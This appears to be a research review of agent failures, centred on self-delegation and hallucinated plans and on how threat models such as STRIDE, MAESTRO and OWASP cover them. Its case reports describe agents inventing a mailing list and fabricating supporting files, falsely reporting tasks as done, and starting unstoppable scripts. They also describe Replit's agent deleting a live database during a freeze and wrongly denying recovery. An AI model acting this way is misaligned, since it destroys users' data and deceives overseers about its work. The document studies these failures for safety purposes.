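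Another 11.6% of episodes involved a wrong diagnosis of the project. The most common cause was that the agent settled on a plausible explanation before gathering enough facts. For example, it might blame cached data for a fault in one file. A plan to clear the cache would meet the definition of a hallucinated plan, because it would work if the explanation were true. This figure is probably the closest that any of the collections comes to a count of hallucinated plans in real work, though some wrong diagnoses never lead to a plan.

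In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Where the log showed a fix, the agent made it without prompting in 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%. When an agent sends a false report to another instance, no developer is reading it at that point.

Tang and colleagues counted only the failures in the logs that a developer objected to. They also merged each subagent's output into its parent's turn, so their figures can't show whether the parent invented something or received the invention from a subagent.

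### Losing control at higher autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used public records of harm instead of user complaints. They started with 3,754 records in two AI incident databases, searched them for agents, and checked each candidate against its news sources. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and a car's driving software.

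The failures were sorted into 12 types, and each incident was coded by the system's level of autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each of the system's contributions. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. All 12 types occurred at both levels but took different forms. At low autonomy, a user typically lost control during a conversation, when the system kept going after being told to stop. At high autonomy, control depended more on setting limits before the work began, or on stopping the agent once it was doing damage.

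High-autonomy incidents differed most from the others in how often people could see the failure but had no time to stop it. This happened in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and six of the 453 others (1%). Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between handing over everything and doing everything themselves. A ban typed into a prompt often doesn't work as such a control, because the model processes it alongside its other instructions and may give it too little weight.

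The researchers conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. The incidents are consistent with this but don't prove it, since nobody ran the same model on the same task under two setups. Most of the high-autonomy cases also come from the later years of the 2016 to 2026 period, so some of the contrast may reflect newer products. Journalists tend to cover severe failures, and the researchers draw no conclusions about frequency from their counts.

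The larger gap for self-delegation is that Wang and colleagues excluded failures that happen entirely among agents and left the study of agents that delegate to other agents for later work. They expect confusion over who is acting, and where information came from, to recur at each handover. If so, a user who already has too little time to stop one agent would find it even harder to stop its subagents, but the incidents they studied do not show whether this happens.

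Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, looked more closely at 30 episodes that users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had reported on GitHub. In 17 of them, a control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. A control that the user had understood correctly failed in only three. No user reported noticing a problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these counts don't show how common such problems are, but they show that even experienced developers can misjudge what an agent is allowed to do.

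### Rare or unseen

The 42 reports of unsanctioned delegation may mean that agents seldom overstep when they start subagents, or that they do so more often than users can tell.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code gave at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. Other products delegate much less. When *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested agents on questions about large programs, two Claude models started subagents in at least 96% of trials, while two Gemini models did so in about 1% or fewer, although they had a tool for it. Some Reddit users will therefore have had no subagents to complain about. But 46% of the posts that described failures came from the community for Claude users, so lack of exposure probably doesn't fully explain why few posts complain about subagents.

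Agents delegate often and users rarely complain, which gives some support to the first reading. Most users may be content with subagents, or may never have set a limit for the agent to break. Missed posts alone are unlikely to explain the low count. The classifier's lowest recall for any category was 0.62. At that rate, 42 detected reports would correspond to about 68 real ones, still only about 1% of the total.

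The survey supports the second reading. Mittal and colleagues place unsanctioned delegation among the failures that participants considered severe but hard to notice. Across categories, those that seemed more serious also tended to seem harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). The evidence about this one category is weak because it comes from at most 17 people, some of whom were only imagining the failure.

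The survey also shows that the failure is not extremely rare among heavy users. Unsanctioned delegation was not among the three categories that participants had experienced least. The most common of those three had happened to five of its 17 raters, so at least five of the participants who rated unsanctioned delegation must have experienced it.

Both readings can be partly right because the category combines two failures. One is starting subagents that the user did not want. In a survey scenario based on real posts, a user asks for small changes to a script, and the agent starts one worker to explore the project and another to write a long design document. The user sees a notice when the first worker starts, and the usage meter has jumped by the time the user stops the run. Other users might complain only about the usage, and the classifier could then count their posts among the 603 reports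 of wasted resources.

The other failure, giving a subagent more authority than the user granted, may not be visible until something breaks. Even then, the user may report only the damage. In the shop example, the engineer would find the orders table missing and post a complaint that the agent deleted it without asking. The post would probably not mention that the main agent had given a subagent permission to delete tables, because the engineer would have no reason to know.

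The low count is therefore modest evidence that unwanted subagents are a minor complaint compared with false reports and stalled work, but it is very little evidence about excess authority. Researchers have studied that problem mostly under computer security terms such as "privilege escalation", in which a program gains rights it should not have. Across all 23 categories, Mittal and colleagues found 214 research landmarks, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops, and only 20 dealt with agents acting for a user whose expectations were at stake. To find out how often subagents receive too much authority, researchers would need complete logs of what the user allowed and what each subagent received.

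## Case reports from running agents

A case report can show that a mechanism occurs and how it unfolds step by step, but not how often it occurs, because people write up the striking cases. It also rarely shows what a single agent would have done in the same position. Most of the cases below concern false premises and false reports. None clearly involves an agent that starts subagents, so they provide less evidence about self-delegation.

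### The mailing list that never existed

AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue a shared goal for weeks. In May and June 2025, the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents worked two hours a day. Each had its own computer, internet access and a memory that it wrote and organised, and they shared a group chat that visitors could join. Four agents took part in the search for the list: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

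AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives the sequence of events:

1. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people. There was no such list.
2. o3 told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet did not report that the list was missing. It created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.
3. All four agents tried to recover the list for four days, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed.
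4. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version included three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets.

The invention was a single-model failure by o3, which had already made up a budget and a phone. It became a shared false record when Sonnet created the file. An agent that searched the shared storage for the list would previously have found nothing, but now it could find a file with the right name. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a subagent that is told to fetch last night's backup and creates an empty folder called "backup".

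Checking the shared files would normally have exposed the false claim, but one of the agents had changed the files to match it. An empty file would also result if a real list had lost its contents, which may be why the agents tried to recover the list instead of doubting that it had existed.

Reid and colleagues use the case as an example in their framework. AI Digest has also published a dated log, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the log's summary, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. The accounts agree that the list was invented and that people tried to correct the agents, but they differ on several details.

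| Detail | AI Digest's recap | AI Digest's log | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the list came up | After the agents had chosen a park for the event | A week before they chose the park | While they were organising the event |
| Length of the search | Four days | "Hours" | Four days, over eight hours per agent |
| Effect of the empty file | Not discussed | Not mentioned | Agents took it as proof that the list was real |
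| How the search ended | The agents gave up | Not stated | A human stepped in |

The date doesn't affect the cause. The figure of over eight hours is slightly too high, since four days of two-hour sessions total at most eight. How the search ended matters more. If the agents gave up by themselves, the group could eventually correct its error, but if a person had to stop them, the search might otherwise have gone on much longer.

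Ten days after its entry about the list, the log records a firm correction from one of the operators about a different false claim, that responses to the event's sign-up form had been lost. The operator thought one agent had invented the lost responses and all the agents had then recorded the claim in their memories. Three days later, Opus checked the form and found eight real sign-ups that the agents had overlooked.

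The sign-up episode suggests that a false claim could spread in the Village without an empty file to support it. According to the recap, the other agents tended to accept o3's claims without question and write them into memory. Reid and colleagues emphasize the file more, arguing that it carried the belief between agents without any message. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet created the file in response to a message from o3. The file probably strengthened a belief that was already spreading through chat and memory.

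False details may have strengthened it further. During the search, according to the log, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is computed from a file's contents, so another agent could easily have taken one as evidence that o3 had opened the file.

Using different models did not prevent any of this. Reid and colleagues point out that the group already included four models from three companies. Variety reduces the chance that every agent will invent the same list, but it doesn't help much if the other agents accept an invented list without checking it.

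The agents did not always use what was shared with the group. Gemini emailed all the other agents one of its pictures for the story, and they ignored it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes Village agents that write onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned but seldom return to them. AI Digest is still investigating why only some information enters the agents' collective memory. The list the agents were trying to find may have lasted because finding it was an unfinished task, while nobody had asked for the guides.

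Neither o3's invention nor Sonnet's file is a distinct risk on its own, because a lone instance could make either mistake. A tester could measure how often a lone instance creates a missing list when asked to look it up, but would not see how the two errors supported each other. o3's claim gave Sonnet a reason to create the file, and the file then made the claim look true to the others.

The case is therefore good evidence that a cascade can depend on the connections between agents, but weaker evidence that the group did worse than one agent would have. Nobody tested o3 alone on the same goal, and it might have written the list into its own memory and searched for just as long. If so, the other three agents would only have multiplied the wasted time by four, which a tester could have predicted from one agent's behaviour.

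### Twenty researchers against six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make running agents fail. Four of the six agents were based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, on its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line, and they could edit their own memory files and instructions.

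Every agent had an owner, but other people could also message it. OpenClaw's security guidance advises against this because the harness isn't meant for several users or for messages from people the owner doesn't trust. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate failure rates. The agents might behave better with one trusted user, or worse with a more determined attacker.

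### Work without an end

In one set of tests, someone who did not own the agents tried four times to trap them in endless work. An agent called Ash received the first three requests, and the fourth went to both Ash and another agent, Flux.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Watch the file system until nothing changes | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Write the time of each check into a file, and watch whether the file becomes out of date | Ash started two background scripts that would never stop |
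| Compare notes with Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself, then recovered after about six minutes |
| Answer each message from the other agent with thoughts and a further question | The agents wrote to each other for about an hour |

The researcher designed the second request so that every check of the file would change it. Ash avoided an endless conversation by writing one script to update the file and another to monitor it, then reported "Setup Complete!" That report was true, but neither script had a condition for stopping. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources and the difficulty of shutting everything down later. It then offered to build a version that could handle more files, and left the first two scripts running.

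A single instance produced this failure, so it is not a distinct risk. The plan wasn't hallucinated either, because everything it relied on existed, but it had no end. A similar fault appeared without any attempt to provoke it. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They eventually fixed this by limiting it to unread messages.

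The fourth request did need two agents, because either one alone would have had no messages to answer. Under their instructions, every reply called for another. The exchange meets the test for a distinct risk, but only in a mild form, because the researcher wrote the loop into the instructions, anyone who read them could have predicted it, and the agents stopped by themselves.

During that hour, the two agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. Flux also scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. OpenClaw can run a scheduled job in a session separate from the agent's main conversation. If Flux's job ran that way, this is the closest any of these cases comes to self-delegation, because Flux would have arranged for an unlimited series of further instances.

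The reported length of the exchange shows why case reports need to be treated with care. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) described a loop that had lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and was still running. The later version gives its length as about an hour. The idea for the test also came from a misunderstanding. An owner had shut Flux down because it seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another agent, but a person had been prompting the two every few messages. Someone watching two agents talk can easily mistake a person's influence for an effect of the interaction.

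The third request led Flux to believe falsely that a second copy of itself existed. Discord labelled Flux's messages with its user ID, and when Flux read them back, it concluded that the copy had written them. It began posting its own source code in public to compare itself with the copy. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did nothing about it.

Shapira and colleagues regard this confusion as unique to communication between agents. The shared channel clearly mattered, but a second agent may not have been necessary, because the messages Flux misread were its own. A tester could try to reproduce the error by showing a single instance a chat log with its own earlier messages. Until then, the case is better classed as a possible single-model failure that ordinary tests would miss.

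Agents can also make contact on a far larger scale without anyone asking them to. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that coordinated with one another in July 2026, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. These instances already existed, so their contact was not self-delegation. It does meet the test for a distinct risk, because an instance working alone cannot coordinate with others.

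### Reports that the system contradicted

Several agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported completing work that they had only partly done or not done at all. In the clearest case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed but not what it was, and the researcher then asked it to delete the email.

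Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. The researcher approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email software on its own machine and reported that the account had been reset and the secret deleted. But the email was stored on the mail provider's servers, where Ash's owner could still see it. The reset had only cut Ash off from its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

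This fits the definition of a hallucinated plan. The plan was drastic, but the secret survived because the plan depended on a false premise, that wiping the local software would also empty the mailbox. Ash acted alone, so a tester could find the failure by giving one agent the same request and then inspecting the mailbox.

The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise its previous day and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that nuclear options work. A day later, people outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" because it had "accessed and deleted confidential information". Nobody had deleted the information. The other agent had probably relied on Ash's post, so Ash's false report had entered another agent's records within about two days. The entry did no known damage, but it shows that a false report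 can spread between agents without an attacker passing it on.

A report can also be true of one part of a system and false of another. When a researcher complained that Ash had published his name without his consent, Ash removed all the researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone. The names were still in the context of its running session, and a second researcher noticed that Ash had acknowledged in a private conversation that it knew the first. Ash then accurately explained the difference between its files and its context, but by then the explanation looked evasive. An agent that received only the words "the record is gone" could not tell which record was meant.

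Promises can fail in a similar way. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later discussed the request, Doug warned that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future. Doug's correction was useful, but the researchers found no lasting entry for it in Mira's memory files. Mira may therefore have gone back to complying once the conversation left its context. In the AI Village, by contrast, the agents wrote a false claim into their memories and kept acting on it.

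### A failure that needed only one agent

The failures in *Agents of Chaos* mostly came from people trying to cause trouble, but in July 2025 a user of Replit's coding agent had a similar experience during his own work. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.

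In an account quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*, the user, Lemkin, said the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote.

Unlike the shop's agent, which relied on a backup that did not exist, Replit's agent denied that an available means of recovery existed. If Lemkin had believed this and started rebuilding the database by hand, his plan would have been based on a false belief about the state of the system.

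A single agent instance could account for everything Lemkin describes. A tester could give one agent a live database, an instruction not to change anything and a working rollback feature, then count how often it deletes the data or misstates the chance of recovery. The deletion and the false answer are both serious, but neither is a risk distinct to self-delegation. A second instance would matter if it acted on the false answer. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, but a parent agent whose subagent reported that every version was gone might have started building a new database over the old one.

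## What threat models cover and leave out

Engineers can build a threat model to look for failures like Replit's before an agent starts work. The published threat models for agents cover parts of both self-delegation and hallucinated plans, but their scenarios mostly involve an attacker. Nobody attacks the online shop in the running example, so an analyst could rule out every listed attack and still leave the agent free to delete the orders table.

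### How STRIDE and PASTA work

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. An analyst draws a diagram of the system's users, programs, stored data and data flows, then considers which of the six apply to each part.

| Threat | What goes wrong | A question about the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user or program | Could a stranger instruct the agent as if they were the engineer? |
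| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Could anyone alter the orders table? |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because no record proves it | Would the logs show which subagent deleted the table? |
| Information disclosure | Private data reaches the wrong person | Could customer records end up in a public bug report? |
| Denial of service | Users can no longer use the system | Could someone stop the shop from taking orders? |
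| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Could the subagent that reads logs gain the right to delete tables? |

The question about tampering should lead the analyst to notice that the repair subagent can delete the orders table, but none of the six questions leads to the missing backup. Everyone at the shop believes the nightly backup exists, so the analyst would probably include it in the diagram, which would then contain the same false premise as the agent's plan.

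PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a longer procedure by Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana. It has seven stages:

1. Set the business and security objectives.
2. List the technology in use.
3. Break the application into parts and trace how data moves between them.
4. Work out who might attack it and how.
5. Look for weaknesses.
6. Model the attacks, often as a tree with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it below.
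7. Estimate the risk and choose countermeasures.

At the shop, the analyst would identify the orders table as essential in stage 1. In stage 4, the analyst might think of an extortionist who wants to destroy it, and the tree in stage 6 would show how that person could get in. The tree would not include an agent that deletes the table while trying to repair it.

### Whether the criticism is fair

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that STRIDE and PASTA treat a system as static and can't represent an agent's reasoning or emergent behaviour. They add that PASTA assumes fixed data flows and an attacker whose goals the analyst knows in advance. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security, is less critical. In its guide *Agentic AI* (2025), OWASP considers both methods useful but wants analysts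 to extend them to cover the weaknesses of AI.

The objection about fixed data flows applies mainly to self-delegation. An analyst who draws the shop's system in the afternoon sees one agent, but by night there are four instances passing briefs and reports to one another. The analyst can fix this fairly easily by drawing one generic subagent, giving it the most authority the harness would allow, and applying the six questions to it.

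Both methods also have trouble with hallucinated plans, because they start from a list of known components and no diagram can include everything a model might imagine. An analyst can instead start from the irreversible actions and write down what must be true before each one, like the preconditions in a formal planning problem. For the deletion, one precondition would be that somebody has opened and tested a backup.

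STRIDE assumes an attacker, but this is less of a problem than its critics suggest because each of its threats corresponds to a property that a system can also lose by accident. Denial of service, for example, is a loss of availability, and the shop loses availability no matter who deletes the orders table. PASTA is harder to adapt because three of its seven stages deal with attackers, the weaknesses they could use, and their attacks.

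### MAESTRO's seven layers

Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It divides an agent system into seven layers, all of which are involved in the shop's loss. An analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross between layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Its part in the shop's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | The model assumes there is a backup |
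| 2. Data operations | Stored and retrieved data | The backup folder is empty |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Code for planning and carrying out actions | The main agent receives only a summary |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and scheduled jobs | The backup job stopped two weeks ago |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, measurements and alerts | No alert told anyone that it had stopped |
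| 6. Security and compliance | Permissions and audits | The repair subagent may delete tables |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Interactions with people and other agents | The subagent reviewing code relies on the false claim |

MAESTRO would therefore help an analyst who already suspected an accident, because its seven layers are places to look for causes. An analyst thinking only of attackers could go through the same layers and check each for break-ins. At layer 4, for instance, that analyst might confirm that no outsider can reach the backup server but not check whether the server is still making backups.

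It isn't always clear which layer a problem belongs to. Subagents fit layer 3 because the harness starts them, but they also fit layer 7 because they are agents that interact. Zambare and colleagues assign ten threats to their main layers in two tables, and the tables differ on four of them, including "multi-agent exploitation", which is in layer 7 in one table and layer 3 in the other. If a company made a different team responsible for each layer, the teams for layers 3 and 7 could each assume that the other was checking the subagents.

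OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and suggests that practitioners consider it. OWASP chose not to organise its own guide around MAESTRO, partly because a formal method can put off newcomers.

### A paper that names both behaviours

Zambare and colleagues used MAESTRO to study an agent that monitors network traffic. In their review of earlier research, they call "self-delegation and hallucinated planning" emergent behaviours. They give the subject one paragraph and define neither term.

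Some citations in that paragraph are a poor match for its claims. For failures of "blind delegation" among several agents, the paper cites *Optimizing delegation between human and AI collaborative agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023), whose title concerns the division of work between people and AI rather than an agent starting its own subagents. The paper also credits Zhang and others with a policy engine that stops an agent when its actions do not match its plan, but the work in the reference list is *Advancing generalizable remote physiological measurement*. Remote physiological measurement tracks signs such as heart rate without touching the body, usually from video.

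Other citations in the paper have similar problems. Zambare and colleagues cite a 2021 paper as evidence that MAESTRO works well on agents, but MAESTRO did not exist until four years later. Much of their case against STRIDE and PASTA rests on a 2019 evaluation of threat modelling methods, which is older than today's language model agents. Some of these may be numbering mistakes, and the criticism of the older methods can be right regardless of its source. But the citations give little reason to accept that self-delegation and hallucinated planning are emergent.

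Neither self-delegation nor hallucinated planning is among the paper's ten threats. The closest threat to a hallucinated plan is "planning and reasoning exploitation", in which an attacker feeds the agent misleading observations, for example by disguising a flood of traffic as load balancing (the normal practice of spreading requests across servers). The closest to self-delegation is multi-agent exploitation, in which one agent sabotages others through shared memory. One threat could also arise by accident, since an agent's goals may shift because of "telemetry drift", a gradual change in the measurements it receives.

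Zambare and colleagues tested two of the ten threats on a prototype:

- **Traffic flood.** They replayed a recorded denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent normally updated its dashboard every seven or eight seconds, and during the attack the gap grew to more than 13 seconds.
- **Poisoned log.** They added 20 false reports of severe attacks to a file of past events. The agent used this file to decide how much traffic to record when it saw something unusual. It normally chose a reasonable time, such as 34 seconds, but with the false reports it recorded for much longer, and the larger files slowed its analysis.

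In the poisoned-log test, the agent acted on a history that had never happened, which makes the test relevant to hallucinated plans. But the researchers wrote that history themselves, so the test can't show how often an agent would invent one. Both tests ran on a single node, and the researchers acknowledge that this provides little evidence about multi-agent behaviour across a distributed system. The paper therefore names self-delegation and hallucinated plans but provides no experimental evidence of either.

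### Scoring a failure that nobody exploits

To decide which threats deserve attention first, Zambare and colleagues give each one a risk score:

R = P × I × E

P is the likelihood of the threat, I is its impact, and E is its exploitability, meaning how easily an adversary could carry it out or guide it. Each is 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. Resource exhaustion gets the highest possible score, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The lowest score among the ten threats is 9.

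Suppose an analyst gives the shop's hallucinated plan a medium likelihood (2) and a high impact (3). The analyst then has to rate its exploitability, although nobody is exploiting it. There are two reasonable answers:

- Exploitability is low because no adversary is involved. The score is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, below all ten threats in the paper.
- Exploitability is high because the failure needs no skill, access or effort from anyone. The score is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, level with the second-highest score in the paper.

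The failure is the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because of a question that doesn't apply to it. Under the first answer, no accident can score above 9, even if it is both very likely and very damaging.

The formula also has problems with attacks. An easy attack is more likely to happen, so E partly repeats P. The ratings are judgements, and one is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. Zambare and colleagues rate the exploitability of knowledge-base poisoning as low, which gives it a score of 9. But after poisoning the log by hand, they conclude that such attacks take little effort when an agent's memory files are unprotected. A high rating would have raised the score to 27.

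Failure mode and effects analysis, an older method from reliability engineering, suits accidents better than threat modeling does. Engineers often score a failure by multiplying its severity, its frequency, and the difficulty of detecting it before it does harm. Difficulty of detection is a useful measure for hallucinated plans. An agent that imagines it has consent would score higher on it than one that imagines a tool, because calling a tool that doesn't exist usually causes an error.

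OWASP has a more elaborate scoring system called AIVSS. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts with a CVSS score, the standard rating of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and adds to it if the system's agents could make the damage worse:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, how long it keeps memories and its interactions with other agents. T depends on whether an exploit exists, and M lowers the score by up to a third if the system has strong safeguards.

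In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a customer-service agent a message that causes errors in the agents after it. The CVSS score is 7.1, F is 8, T is 0.97 because a working exploit exists, and M is 1 because there are no effective safeguards. The agents add 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25 points, which brings the total to 9.4, in the "critical" range.

If the same cascade starts by accident, none of the three settings for T fits well. T is 1 when attackers are already using an exploit, 0.97 when someone has demonstrated one, and 0.5 when none is known. The most literal choice is 0.5, which lowers the total to 8.3. That rates only "high", even if the accident happens every week. The CVSS score would also be doubtful, because it depends partly on how complex the attack is and what access the attacker needs.

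OWASP recognises part of this problem. It says that agents behave unpredictably and calls for a shift from "exploitability" to "probability". But the formula still has a term for exploits and none for how often failures happen.

The formula also captures little about self-delegation. An agent scores 0.5 on the multi-agent factor if it coordinates with one or two known agents and 1 if it takes part in complex orchestration. In the example above, raising this score from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.14 points. No factor measures how many subagents an agent may start, how deep the tree may grow, or how many instances receive dangerous permissions, although these determine the total risk in the branching model.

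AIVSS does include some good advice for unprovoked failures. When most of a score comes from the agent factors rather than the software flaw, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the flaw. For the shop, that would mean removing the agent's permission to delete tables.

### OWASP's catalogue of agent threats

OWASP's guide, revised in December 2025, lists 17 threats. The closest to a hallucinated plan is T5, "cascading hallucination attacks". In the introduction, OWASP explains that an agent can produce false information and then reinforce it through its memory, its tools or other agents. In OWASP's example, which involves no attacker, one agent mistakes a suspicious payment for a legitimate one, and later agents accept the judgement and act on it.

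The detailed entry for T5 then treats it as an attack. An attacker is behind all of its four scenarios, which involve false product details, invented addresses for software services, a false medical guideline and false exchange rates. An analyst who read only this entry could reasonably conclude that a system closed to outsiders was safe from T5.

Another threat, T7, covers "misaligned and deceptive behaviours". In its summary table, OWASP allows for cases with no direct malicious input, but distinguishes them from hallucinations because they come from advanced reasoning and not from random error. The shop's plan is a hallucination, so it doesn't fit T7, and it isn't an attack, so it doesn't fit the detailed description of T5. Only the guide's introduction clearly covers it.

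The order of the guide's questions could also lead an analyst to skip T5. OWASP's decision path has six questions, each leading to a group of threats. T5 comes under the second, which is whether the agent relies on stored memory. The shop's agent keeps no records from one night to the next, so an analyst might answer no and move on. A careful reader would answer yes, because OWASP counts the earlier steps of the current run as short-term memory.

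None of the six questions covers whether an agent can start other agents. The last one covers systems of interacting agents, but the threats listed under it involve attackers or malicious or compromised agents. In one scenario, an attacker gains extra rights by passing a request back and forth between agents, each of which assumes that another has already checked it. The shop's subagents could make the same assumption about the backup without any attacker.

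Self-delegation appears more directly in two other parts of the guide. Under resource overload (T4), OWASP warns that agents can trigger their own tasks and start additional processes, which can increase their resource use exponentially. Under privilege compromise (T3), it warns that agents can inherit permissions and pass on roles, and recommends that they not delegate privileges to one another unless a predefined workflow allows it. This is stricter than attenuation, which lets a parent pass on any authority it already has.

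The Replit incident shows that a failure with no attacker is hard to classify. OWASP's guide describes an agent that hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. It lists the case under supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component before it reaches the user, though nobody did so at Replit. In the same month, OWASP (2025) used the incident as its example of a rogue agent when it announced a separate list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. An analyst looking for precedents to the shop's accident would have to guess which heading to look under.

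### The Top 10 and the spread of faults

The *Top 10* is shorter than the guide, and OWASP prepared it with more than 100 specialists. The most relevant entries here are ASI08, on cascading failures, and ASI10, on rogue agents.

ASI08 comes close to distinguishing single-model failures from emergent risks. OWASP, as quoted by the security company Adversa AI, says ASI08 concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". It would therefore cover the invented backup's effect on the other subagents, but not the invention itself. This division is sensible, but an analyst who checks only ASI08 will ask how a false claim could spread and not how to stop the first instance from making it.

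PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, another security company's summary, links the two behaviours more closely. It explains that errors can get past step-by-step human approval because agents plan and delegate on their own. It describes a pattern called "planner-executor coupling", in which a planner hallucinates unsafe steps and an executor runs them automatically. The shop's failure fits this pattern, except that its agent created its own planner during the run.

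The rogue agent category is a worse fit for the shop's agent, which has no hidden goal and never leaves its assigned task. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training course for developers, defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* is broader because it covers what an agent does after it begins to diverge, whatever the cause. The patterns it lists include hidden goals, hijacked workflows and collusion. Monitoring for suspicious behaviour could miss the shop's agent, because deleting and restoring a damaged table is a normal way to repair a database.

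AIVSS covers accidents better in its risk descriptions than in its formula. In those descriptions, OWASP notes that a hallucination can spread from agent to agent by accident or because an attacker caused it. It also lists "harmful collaboration", in which many agents follow instructions that are individually safe but cause damage in combination. This meets the test for a distinct risk, because checking each agent alone would reveal nothing wrong.

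Several other AIVSS entries apply to self-delegation. One describes temporary permissions that remain after a task ends. Another describes an agent that gets restricted data by asking a more privileged agent to fetch it. OWASP also scores an example in which an attacker takes over an orchestrator, a central agent that coordinates others, and notes that the orchestrator can pass its identity and permissions to subagents. The score rounds to 10, but the example doesn't show how to rate an orchestrator that makes a mistake without an attacker's involvement.

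### Microsoft, the Gradient Institute and NIST

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a catalogue of agent failures. The team interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted groups across the company to prepare it. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the catalogue as covering safety failures as well as security failures.

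The most prominent categories are still about attackers. Feedbagel's *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*, a news summary, lists four failures that the taxonomy's first version treated as new with agents: compromise, injection, impersonation and manipulation of an agent's workflow. In June 2026 the team added seven more, including supply chain compromise and goal hijacking. The title of Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) indicates that the revision draws on a year of red teaming. Red teaming is a good way to discover what attackers can do, but it is less likely to find failures that nobody provokes.

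The framework by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute starts from interactions between agents rather than from attacks. It covers cascading reliability failures and subagents that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. At the shop, such a subagent might try to restore the table an hour after the main agent had finished and the engineer had repaired the database by hand.

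Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems by who governs them:

- One organisation controls every agent.
- Several organisations share an environment and agree on rules.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists.

Most self-delegation belongs in the first group, because a parent and its subagents usually run in one company's harness. That company can change every agent's permissions without asking anyone else. But if a subagent calls another company's agent for help, the first company can limit only what its own subagent sends, not what the other agent does with it.

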